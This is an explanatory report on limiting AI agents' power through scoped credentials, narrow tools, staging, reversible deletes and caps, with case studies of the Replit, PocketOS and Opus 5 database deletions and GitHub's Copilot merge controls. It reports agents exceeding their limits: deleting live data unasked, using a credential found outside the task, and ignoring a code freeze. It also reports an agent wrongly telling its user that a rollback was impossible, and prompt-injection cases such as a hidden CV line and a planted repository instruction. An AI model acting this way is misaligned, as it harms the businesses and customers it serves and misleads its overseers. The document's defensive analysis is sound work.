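# Least-privilege, reversible and spending-capped designs for AI systems that take actions

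## What it means to give an AI system limited power to act

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software or sending messages. Whoever deploys one has to decide how much it may do on its own. An advisory AI only produces answers and leaves any action to a person. An agent with unrestricted access can do whatever its software accounts permit. An agent with limited authority falls between the two, because it may act, but only within limits enforced by something other than its language model's judgment.

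Customer refunds are a convenient example because a shop can run them at all three levels. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a case from a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. A customer wants to return a tablet that cost $989.70 and have the money refunded to a Mastercard. But the customer paid with a gift card, and the shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's profile.

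An advisory system would look up the order and tell a clerk to refund the gift card. This saves the clerk some reading, but every refund still needs a person. An agent with limited authority issues the refund itself, through software that blocks any payment the policy doesn't allow. An agent that acts freely has a full login to the payment system and can send any sum to any account. Whether it sends the money to the Mastercard instead of the gift card depends on how well it reads the policy and how hard the customer pushes.

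### Five kinds of limit

A credential is a key, token or password that proves to a system that the holder may act. A scoped credential is valid only for named actions, resources or a set time. The refund agent's token, for example, might let it only read orders and create refunds until the end of the day. The payment system checks the token on every request and refuses anything it doesn't cover. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent connected to GitHub, where programmers store code in projects called repositories. With a broad token, the agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can reach. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise one repository's open issues. Security engineers use the term blast radius for the most damage that one error or one misused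 credential can do, and with the broad token that damage could extend to all of those repositories.

Narrow tools limit the requests an agent can make. An agent uses outside software through tool calls, which are requests with arguments that the agent supplies. A shop could give its agent a tool that runs any command on the order database. Or it could offer a refund tool that takes only an order number and looks up the amount and payment method itself, so the agent can't send the money to a different card. Either the tool's own code or a check that runs before the tool enforces the limit. *LedgerAgent* uses a check. In the tablet case, the agent had already promised the Mastercard refund and the customer had agreed. The check compared the proposed call with the order record, rejected it and returned the reason, and the agent then still completed the return correctly. This single run was chosen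 to illustrate the design, so it doesn't show how often agents succeed after a rejected call.

A staging environment is a copy of a live system where an agent can try changes without affecting users. The agent has credentials for the copy but not the original, which confines its changes to the copy. Staging does little for a single refund, since the customer wants real money, but it helps a good deal when an agent rewrites the refund rules or corrects ten thousand order records. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports trials in which the experimenters silently withdrew an agent's permission to release its work. The system checked the permission at the moment of release, and after eleven of twelve withdrawals the agents published to staging instead. Their instructions had named staging as the fallback, which probably explains much of the result.

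Making an agent's actions reversible limits how long its mistakes last, rather than what it may do. With a soft delete, for instance, a deletion takes effect only after a waiting period, during which someone can cancel it. A shop can likewise hold each refund for a day before the money moves. The system that keeps the old record or holds the payment enforces this limit, and an agent's assurance that it can undo its actions is no substitute.

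Many actions cannot be fully undone. An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state, as with a refund still in its waiting period. It is compensable if nobody can undo it but a later action, called a compensating action, can offset it. Once a refund has reached the customer, for example, the shop can only charge the customer again, and the customer may dispute the charge. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists issued refunds, cancelled reservations and nonrefundable tickets as cases that may need compensation rather than rollback. An action is irreversible if nothing afterwards makes up for it, as when an agent emails a customer's home address to a stranger. Formal definitions of reversibility exist, but these plain ones are enough for most cases. An action's class can also change over time, so a refund that is reversible at noon may be only compensable the next day.

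A spending cap limits what an agent may spend per transaction, per period or in total. The payment system, or a separate budget counter, enforces the cap by refusing any payment that would exceed it. A cap of $200 per refund, with no other limit, still lets an agent pay out $20,000 in a hundred refunds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and concludes that the lack of limits on the combined effect of an agent's calls is one of the two main gaps in existing mechanisms.

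OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk before choosing controls. The rating depends on whether the tool can change data, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. In the guide's example of a refund agent, a person handles large refunds, at least until the company has more confidence in the agent.

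### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Scoped credentials and narrow tools apply a principle much older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) list eight design principles for computer protection. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that a program with few permissions can do little harm by accident. They added that it also leaves fewer programs to audit for possible misuse. In their airline example, a booking clerk can make and cancel reservations but can't print the passenger list, so a police request for the list has to go to the right manager.

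They also wanted a system to check every access, and to start from no access and add permissions one by one. If a needed permission is missing, the system refuses a legitimate request and somebody soon complains, whereas a gap in a list of prohibitions may go unnoticed for years.

Least privilege helps less when a program needs its permissions but uses them for the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable code, had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the billing file. A user who had learned that file's name gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its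 billing records.

Nobody had broken in, and every check had passed. Hardy argued that the compiler "serves two masters" because it held some authority from the company and some from the user, and had no way to specify which it was using. Narrower permissions would have only partly solved the problem. A compiler with access to the statistics file alone couldn't have destroyed the bills, but a user could still have made it overwrite the statistics. Hardy proposed using capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove the holder's right to an object. The user would supply a ticket for the output file with each request, so a user without a ticket for the billing file couldn't name it as the output. A refund agent is in the same position as the compiler, since it has the shop's authority to pay and the customer's account of what the payment should be.

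### Why agents are harder to confine than ordinary programs

An ordinary phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and an outsider can examine the code to see whether the list is reasonable. An agent, however, gets its task in a sentence from the user. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", where GitLab is a code-hosting service. Under least privilege, the agent can open issue 745, write in its comment box and touch nothing else, but nobody could have written that rule before the request arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. Wiping its working context at that point is safe, but the agent loses whatever it had learned.

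The GitHub token has the same problem. A read-only token for one repository is enough for the summary, but the user may next ask for a fix to a failing build, which requires write access. Deployers therefore have to choose between broad permissions, which grant power the task may not need, and narrow ones, which lead to more approval requests. Letting the model choose may not solve the problem. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites work in which models tend to give their subordinate agents too much access. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

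The text an agent reads can also change its task while it works. In prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in that text and the agent follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's model that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. Someone could try the same on a refund agent with a comment on a support ticket. One test in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) uses a comment in which the customer claims a staff member has already agreed to a full refund.

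Engineers were able to prevent SQL injection in websites because database software can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next piece of text. David C doubts that anyone will prevent prompt injection completely and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Designers also can't simply forbid agents to take direction from what they read. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent learns to use a tool from the tool's documentation. An agent summarising one issue may also rightly decide to read another issue that the first depends on.

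A designer can limit the access a redirected agent has. In an attack that Parkinson and colleagues describe, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A read-only token limited to the public repository would have prevented this, even if the model had tried to follow the instruction.

### Instructions and enforced limits

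The easiest way to restrict an agent is to state the rules in its prompt, the text a company gives the model before the conversation starts. For example, the retail policy in *τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of the benchmark that supplied the tablet case, requires the agent to establish the customer's identity, refuse requests about anyone else, and get an explicit yes before changing an order.

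*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) tested such a rule with a simulated customer who wanted a refund to a PayPal account that hadn't paid for the order. The customer was instructed to threaten a complaint and resist any transfer to a human. Models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, then among the strongest, broke the rule even though it was in the prompt. When a check was added to the tool call that processes returns, the agent refused the PayPal refund and passed the case to a person.

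Newer models may well handle this customer better, but they would still offer a weaker kind of assurance than a check in ordinary code, which gives the same answer to the same request however persuasive the customer is. A rule that exists only in a model's training or prompt holds with some probability, and Christodorescu and colleagues argue that an attacker facing a safeguard that is right 99% of the time can keep looking for the 1% of cases where it fails. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can misuse a credential that was never in the system, so this protection should hold as agents grow more capable. That seems right, as long as the agent can't reach another copy of the credential.

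Enforced limits cover only what somebody thought to write down. In its security guidance on agent permissions, Microsoft warns against relying on prompts in place of hard boundaries, but it also describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they allow actions that no one authorised as a whole.

### Two questions for the cases

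A design that limits an AI agent's power should be judged by how much useful work the agent can still do and which harms it can still cause. *PRISM* (2026) replaces the common practice of granting an agent every available tool for a whole session with narrower roles that depend on the task. By its measure, the blast radius fell from 100% to 15.9%, and the agent completed 78.2% of its tasks. How much useful work was lost depends on how many tasks the same agent completes with every tool, and a business would also want to know which tasks failed.

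*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* describes a harm that no restriction on the refund tools would prevent. A user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer. None of the agent's tools can issue a credit, so the limit holds, but the agent can still falsely tell the customer that the credit is on its way.

Limiting an AI system's power to act bears on the argument that humanity may get only one try with a sufficiently powerful AI, because a serious failure could leave nobody able to correct it. Limits that keep each mistake small or reversible would allow many tries. They help only if they still hold for an AI that powerful, and if the harm doesn't come through actions they permit.

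## Two deleted databases: Replit in 2025 and PocketOS in 2026

PocketOS is a small American company whose software manages bookings, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database while working on something else, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page. Nine months earlier, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service for creating software in a web browser by describing it to an AI, when Replit's agent deleted the app's live database. Both owners eventually got their data back. Replit had put no barrier between its agent and the live data, while PocketOS and its hosting company had several barriers that the agent went around.

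### What happened at PocketOS

Most of this sequence of events comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, posted on X the day after the deletion. He was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A company called Railway hosted PocketOS's systems and kept the database on a volume, a unit of disk storage that keeps its data when the program using it restarts.

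The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token for Railway's API, which programs use to send Railway commands, and it searched until it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains for PocketOS's services. The agent used it to send a single request, a volumeDelete command with the volume's identifier. Railway's system then deleted the volume, which held the live database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

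When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume's identifier. This explanation, which news outlets called a confession, is weak evidence of why the model acted, because a language model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible account whether or not it is true. The agent also quoted an instruction not to run destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. The deletion didn't go through git, the program that tracks versions of code, so a model could have followed that rule exactly and still sent the request.

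Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Crane points to a line in Railway's documentation warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. He restored the database from the newest copy he could find, which was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived at the rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients had no account in the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

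Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data, and he suspected it couldn't. But Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a 27 April post in which Crane says Railway has recovered the data, apparently all of it.

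Articles from the days between are therefore out of date on whether the data was recovered. Techzine, for example, reported that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the last few months of data. A later legal commentary in Mondaq mentions the recovery but describes a 30-hour outage, which seems to be how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote his post. By then PocketOS was running again on the old copy, but it lacked its recent data for about two to three days.

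### Whether a narrower token existed

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane wrote that every token is "effectively root", meaning its holder can do anything the account can do, and that users can't restrict a token by operation, environment or resource. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, its engineer Abdelwahab wrote that the right scope existed but PocketOS's token had the widest one.

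He lists four levels:

- An account token reaches everything its owner can reach, in every workspace (the area that a team shares).
- A workspace token reaches one workspace.
- A project token reaches one project, and can be limited to a single environment such as staging.
- OAuth, a standard way of signing in to one service through another, is for outside apps. The user approves particular permissions in the browser and the app receives a token with only those.

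Railway has the stronger argument about environments, because a version of its *Public API Reference* from before the incident describes project tokens that work in only one environment. Crane's claim that all tokens carried full permissions is therefore wrong, and Mondaq's commentary repeats it.

Crane was right about operations, though. A customer asked on Railway's forum for a read-only token and was told that tokens inherit their user's access (mariocodesforfun, *API Token Read Only Access*). To get a weaker token, the customer would have to invite a user with a weaker role. Another customer later asked for read-only tokens, for peace of mind when working with AI agents.

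I think this part of the dispute matters most, since the token's job was to manage domains.

Those domains probably belonged to the live service. If so, even a project token would have needed access to the live environment. Railway describes project tokens as limited to an environment but excludes no action within it, so the narrowest token that could do the job might still have been able to delete the live volume. A token valid only for domain changes could not have deleted the volume, but none of the three kinds that customers could create in the dashboard, Railway's website for managing projects, was limited in that way.

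PocketOS ended up with the widest token. Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. In the menu described in Railway's *Public API*, a user who selects "No workspace" gets an account token, though the label sounds like less access. Advice on the forum also favored account tokens. The customer jjao, who started the thread *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, learned that only an account token, not a workspace token, would work for the resources in question. Another customer, pascal, wanted a scoped token, and someone suggested using an account token if the narrower one caused difficulties. Railway knew that people struggled with this. When it launched its OAuth login in January, Railway (2026) described users creating a token, pasting it into another company's platform and hoping they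 had set the right permissions.

Some people on social media blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," he replied, according to Information Age. The distinction makes little practical difference to anyone deploying an agent, because an agent that can read every file on a developer's computer can use every credential stored there, whatever its task. Its real permissions therefore include everything those credentials allow.

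### Two ways to delete a volume

Until August 2025, deleting a volume on Railway was permanent. Railway (2025) then introduced a soft delete, with a 48-hour grace period in which the owner could restore the volume with a click. The grace period covered deletions made in the dashboard, but a volumeDelete request sent through the API still took effect immediately.

Abdelwahab attributes the difference to what existing users expected. Companies build and release their software with automated scripts that rely on the API to do what an authenticated caller requests. This is reasonable if accidents come from people clicking the wrong button, while programs delete only what a programmer decided they should. An agent is a program that composes its own requests, so it can make a hurried person's mistakes through an API that has no protection against them. The request carried a valid token, although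 Mondaq calls it unauthenticated. The problem was that Railway's API had no further check to apply.

On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the API now wait 48 hours too, and gave the PocketOS case as the reason. In Abdelwahab's account, the agent's request set off a cascading delete, which also removes anything that depends on the deleted item, and this made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well. It also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or a natural disaster, whether or not a customer has set up any backups. Abdelwahab doesn't state which copy PocketOS's data came from.

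Even so, Crane's complaint about the backups holds up fairly well. A backup doesn't help if one command can delete both it and the original, and that was true of every recent backup PocketOS could see or use. The data survived because Railway still had something its customer couldn't reach, but the rental firms had to get through Saturday without the data.

Railway's reply also listed several existing protections that did not prevent the deletion. Staged changes let a customer collect modifications to a project, review them and then apply them together. Administrators can hide the settings of a restricted environment from ordinary members. They can also turn on Guardrails, but its two policies cover public web addresses and network connections, so neither would have blocked a deletion. Cooper's first response to Crane was that the deletion shouldn't have been possible and that Railway had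 tests for this. The tests that Abdelwahab describes are for Railway's own agent, which holds destructive operations for the user to review, but PocketOS was using Cursor's agent.

Railway wants agents to connect through its MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools over a common protocol for linking AI models to other software. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may reach. The tokens are short-lived and are not stored in a file on the user's machine. An example in Railway's documentation shows an access token that expires after 3,600 seconds. If Crane's domain token had expired after an hour, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. The protection is weaker for apps that also hold a refresh token, which Railway describes as a way to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. Anyone who finds a refresh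 token, along with whatever else the app needs to use it, can keep renewing the access.

An agent that can run commands on a developer's computer can ignore the MCP server and call the API directly, as the PocketOS agent did, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. Narrowing a token's permissions also helps only if the systems that accept the token enforce those limits. In an attack on Railway in October 2026, an internal system accepted a credential meant only for completing builds, which let the attacker read other builds' stored data (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, *Incident Report*, 2026).

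The 48-hour delay is the most valuable of the changes because it applies however the request arrives. But it protects only volumes, so it wouldn't help if an agent logged in to a database and emptied the tables. Somebody also has to notice the deletion within 48 hours. Crane noticed within minutes, but if an unattended agent deletes a volume on a Friday afternoon, the deletion becomes final on Sunday afternoon.

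### Replit and the rollback that worked

Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry. In July 2025 he had spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and about as many company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should be changed, and had repeated this to the agent eleven times in capitals. The agent kept making changes. When some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that wiped the live data. When questioned, it wrote that it had "panicked" and acted without permission, according to messages quoted by Tom's Hardware.

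The freeze existed only in the conversation, and SaaStr found no way to enforce one on Replit. Replit gave each app a single database for both development and live use, so the agent had no other database to work on. SaaStr admits that this setup had never occurred to the team.

When Lemkin asked about undoing the damage, the agent told him that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every version, as LatestLY quotes him. He ran the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit had already written in its quick-start guide that a rollback returns the app to an earlier checkpoint and reverses database changes too, as The Stack points out. Fast Company, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, also reported that Replit could recover the data. So Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* gives the wrong impression when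 it describes a deletion without rollback.

Lemkin and many headlines said that the agent had lied. SaaStr itself suggests instead that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and made up an answer. Either way, Lemkin nearly lost the data because the agent wrongly told him that he couldn't undo the deletion. People need a way to check what data they can recover without relying on the agent that deleted it.

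Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. The agent would work on the development database by default and could consult Replit's documentation. SaaStr welcomed these changes but noted that the planning mode is not an enforced code freeze. It protects the app only while the user stays in it, and the agent cannot build anything during that time.

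Separating the databases makes development less convenient. With one database, a new column that the agent adds is live immediately. With two, a person or a tool has to repeat the change on the live copy. The separation began as a beta feature for new apps, according to Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*, a summary of Replit's announcement. Replit chose drizzle-kit, an existing deterministic tool, to carry changes across, according to Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, so a model doesn't improvise the commands that reach live data. The separation still can't make every change safe. If the agent removes a column in development and the user releases that change, the live column and its contents may also be deleted.

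Replit can separate only the databases it manages. Its current documentation tells users to check whether they have connected their own database, because the app may be using that one instead of the built-in pair.

### A live database in the place of a test one

In July 2026, an agent reportedly destroyed live data with a command that didn't look destructive. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells the case from one developer's Reddit post, so the details are less certain than in the other two cases. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it read the code, run commands and fix problems in the database's structure and content.

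The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. To compare two versions of a structure, Prisma uses a "shadow" database, a throwaway one that it wipes and rebuilds from the project's saved list of past changes. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address for the shadow database, so Prisma wiped the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated list. All 22 tables lost their contents, including user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared entirely because the outdated list didn't include them.

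Unlike Replit's agent, this one stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. Backups and other sources held most of the information, but he still had to rebuild the site and refill the database. The command was called "migrate diff", which sounds like a harmless comparison, so a person approving commands one by one could easily have let it through.

### Which limits would have stopped each loss

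The table applies the five kinds of limit to the three cases.

| Limit | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped credential | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it if limited to domain changes | Would have stopped it |
| Narrow tools | Would have stopped it | Existed, but the agent bypassed them through the API | Would have stopped it |
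| Staging environment | Absent; would have stopped it | Existed, but the agent left it with a token it found | Absent; would have stopped it |
| Reversible actions | Worked, and shortened the loss | Existed in the dashboard, bypassed through the API; would have shortened the loss | Partial backups shortened the loss |
| Spending cap | No effect | No effect | No effect |

A scoped credential is the most dependable of these, provided the agent can't find a wider one. For the Opus 5 website, a database login without the right to drop or empty tables would have made Prisma's reset fail. It would also have stopped the agent from making some of the repairs the developer wanted, and a read-only login would have stopped all of them. The agent could have done the whole job with a login that worked only on a separate copy of the database. Replit chose roughly this arrangement, which preserves most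 of the agent's usefulness because building and testing an app rarely requires real customer records.

PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment, but the token in the unrelated file also worked on the live one. Moving that token off the machine would have made changing domains slightly harder for Crane, but the agent did not need the token for its task.

Narrow tools failed at PocketOS for a similar reason, because the agent could also run any command on the computer. A list of narrow tools limits an agent only if the agent doesn't also have a general-purpose tool. Preventing the Opus 5 case would have required a comparison tool that fills in the address of a throwaway database itself and accepts no other. A filter that looks for words such as "delete" would have missed the command in that case, and other automatic checks that block destructive commands can have the same weakness.

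None of the ways of undoing an action would have prevented the first few minutes of damage, but they would have made it much shorter. If the 48-hour delay had covered the API in April, Crane could probably have restored the volume the same afternoon, and the rental firms would have had their bookings on Saturday morning. Restoring an older copy also loses newer data. Replit's rollback discards everything after the checkpoint, including legitimate work, and a busy shop that restores this morning's database loses the orders placed since. Research on rollback aims to reduce this loss by undoing an agent's actions more selectively.

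A spending cap wouldn't have helped in any of the three cases, since deleting data costs nothing. Railway capped API requests at 1,000 an hour, according to its *Public API Reference*, but the agent needed only one request to delete the data. A cap on deletions of live volumes would have to be zero to stop a first mistake, with a person able to raise it when a deletion is wanted.

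## Coding agents whose changes wait for a person to merge them

Programmers had a way to keep unfinished work out of a live product long before AI agents. A code repository keeps the official version of the code on its default branch. To change the code, someone makes a separate copy, called a branch, and edits that. They then ask others to accept the change by opening a pull request, a page that lists every line they would add or remove. Automated tests run on the copy, and colleagues read the lines and comment. If someone accepts the change, the hosting service merges the branch into the official version. Many companies release the new version soon afterwards, sometimes with no further human step.

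Suppose a shop asks a coding agent to extend its refund period from 14 days to 30. The agent changes the number on its branch and opens a pull request. A test may fail because another part of the program still assumes 14 days, or a reviewer may notice that the agent has also extended the period for gift cards. Customers see neither mistake because the live shop still runs the old code. A pull request therefore works as a staging environment for code, much like Railway's staged changes.

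### What GitHub's agent may do

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, delivers its work through pull requests. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a user gives it a task, such as fixing a bug, and it works in a temporary cloud environment, where it can read and edit code and run tests. For each task, it can change only one repository and open only one pull request. Each session can last at most 59 minutes, and no setting extends this limit.

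The agent can push code (send it to the repository) only to a single branch, which can't be the default branch. GitHub normally creates a new branch for the task, but if a user mentions the agent on an existing pull request, it can push to that pull request's branch instead. Only people with write access to the repository can start the agent, and it never receives comments from anyone else. A trusted user might still assign it a stranger's bug report that contains planted instructions, so GitHub first removes hidden text from the report, though visible text still reaches the agent.

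This agent would have had a harder time repeating what happened at PocketOS, because a fresh cloud environment doesn't contain a developer's old files, where it could search for tokens. The company chooses which secrets to give the agent, and GitHub lets the company store others where the agent's sessions can't read them. But if the company gives the agent the password to its live database, the agent can change the data without opening a pull request.

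The agent can't approve or merge any pull request, or mark its own draft as ready for review. The person who gave it the task can't approve the result either. Otherwise, in a repository that requires approval from someone other than a change's author, a programmer could get around the rule by having the agent write the change. In a repository that requires no approvals, one person can presumably have the agent write a change and then merge it alone.

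Code can also do harm before anyone merges it, because testing code means running it. GitHub Actions runs scripts called workflows in response to events in a repository, such as the arrival of new code. Workflows often run tests, but they may also hold passwords and have permission to change the repository. An agent misled by a planted instruction could alter a workflow, or a test that the workflow runs, to send those passwords to a stranger. So by default, workflows don't run on the agent's changes until someone with write access clicks a button. GitHub advises that person to check changes to workflow files especially closely.

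The tests in a GitHub Actions workflow don't run on the Copilot coding agent's changes until a person approves the run. A setting described in GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) lets administrators remove this step to get results faster. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. This could also weaken the agent's restriction to a single branch, since a workflow that runs the agent's code may be able to write to other branches.

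The table lists the main defaults and what an administrator can do about them.

| Default | What an administrator can change |
|---|---|
| The agent pushes to one branch and never to the default branch | GitHub describes no way to turn this off |
| The agent can't approve or merge | GitHub describes no way to turn this off, but a separate AI reviewer can give approvals |
| Workflows wait for a person's click | Can let them run at once |
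| Security and quality checks run before the agent asks for review | Can turn off individual checks |
| A firewall restricts the agent's internet access | Can customise it or turn it off |
| The repository's rules apply to the agent | Can exempt the agent from selected rules |

People have ordinary reasons to use these switches. CodeQL, one of the security checks, searches code for vulnerabilities and can take a long time on some projects, according to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026). The exemption from rules exists because the agent can't obey all of them. When GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) announced it, the agent couldn't sign its changes cryptographically, so a repository that required signatures had to exempt the agent or do without it. The agent can now sign, but other rules may still block it.

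Copilot code review, a GitHub product separate from the cloud agent, reads pull requests and comments on them. Since August, GitHub has let it start automatically on pull requests written by the cloud agent (GitHub, 2026). Its approvals didn't count towards a repository's required number until September, when GitHub added a setting that makes them count (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default, and administrators can choose which files the reviewer may approve. With it on, one AI system may supply the approval that another AI system's change needs. A person still has to merge the cloud agent's draft, but might not look at it closely.

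### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers mainly used Cursor and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rather than GitHub's agent. By the end of that period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

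Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month each in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The share that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as roughly steady, although the unmerged share grew by two thirds. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share than before. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

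Not all of the doubling came from AI. To estimate how much did, He and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers over the same months. Developers started at different times, and 113 of the 564 in this analysis never started. The comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between developers and of anything that affected everyone in a given month, such as a holiday or pressure from the new target. The main estimate is that AI, at the amount of use seen in April 2026, raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level.

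Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so even the 1.46 figure doesn't isolate the tools' effect. If someone took up Claude Code in the same month as they began a busy project, the estimate would include the extra work as an effect of the tool. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with people who hadn't started yet, give average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with months of practice. That is plausible, but the size of the effect is still much less certain than its direction.

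They call their estimates an "upper envelope" because the company was a nearly ideal place to try this. It was young, enthusiastic about AI and willing to pay for unlimited use, and much of its code was new. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Starting to use AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Companies with decades-old software, such as some banks, therefore have little reason to expect gains as large as this company's.

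All changes in the study went through pull requests. No comparison group had agents that wrote straight to the official code, so the study can't show how much the merge step reduced output. It does show that a company can roughly double its output with the step formally in place.

### From written code to released software

Customers may never use a merged change. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows work past the merge, using records from more than 100,000 GitHub developers and data on their use of AI tools. It is a matched event study, which pairs developers who adopt a tool with similar developers who don't and compares the two groups before and after the adoption date. Commits, the individual saved changes that make up a pull request, rose by a cumulative 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

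Much less of the increase reached users. MIT Sloan's summary of the paper gives increases of 50% in projects and 30% in releases. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. They attribute the shrinking effect to the stages that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra AI effort would be useless without a proportional increase in human effort.

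A simplified calculation gives a sense of how low 0.25 is. With that elasticity, and equal weight on AI effort A and human effort H, the standard formula for output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Raising A to 2.8, an increase of 180%, while people do no more than before raises output to only 1.24. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it to just 1.26. The equal weights are an illustration and the paper's own model has several stages, but the same thing happens in any version with so low an elasticity. Once code is plentiful, almost all further output has to come from more human effort or from steps that no longer need people.

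Matching can't rule out that developers adopted agents because they were about to start something big. That would inflate the 180% figure, but probably the 30% figure too, so the gap between them is more trustworthy than either number. The cause of the gap is harder to establish, because slow human review would produce it, but so would agents that save their work in more and smaller commits, or projects that need longer than the study period to reach a release. The lack of extra app usage may have little to do with review, since people have limited time for new apps.

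### When reviewers can't keep up

Suppose a team used to receive 100 pull requests a week and review all of them. Agents raise the number to 300, but better tools and extra reviewers let the team review only 200. A third of the pull requests now go unreviewed, and the team can let them wait, drop them or accept them unread.

If the excess pull requests wait, the queue grows by 100 a week. After ten weeks it holds 1,000, and a new one waits five weeks. By then the main codebase may have changed so much that the new code no longer fits. Dropping the excess pull requests wastes what the team paid for them, though the loss is small if the team can tell which changes matter least. Either way, the team merges at most twice as much as before, rather than three times as much.

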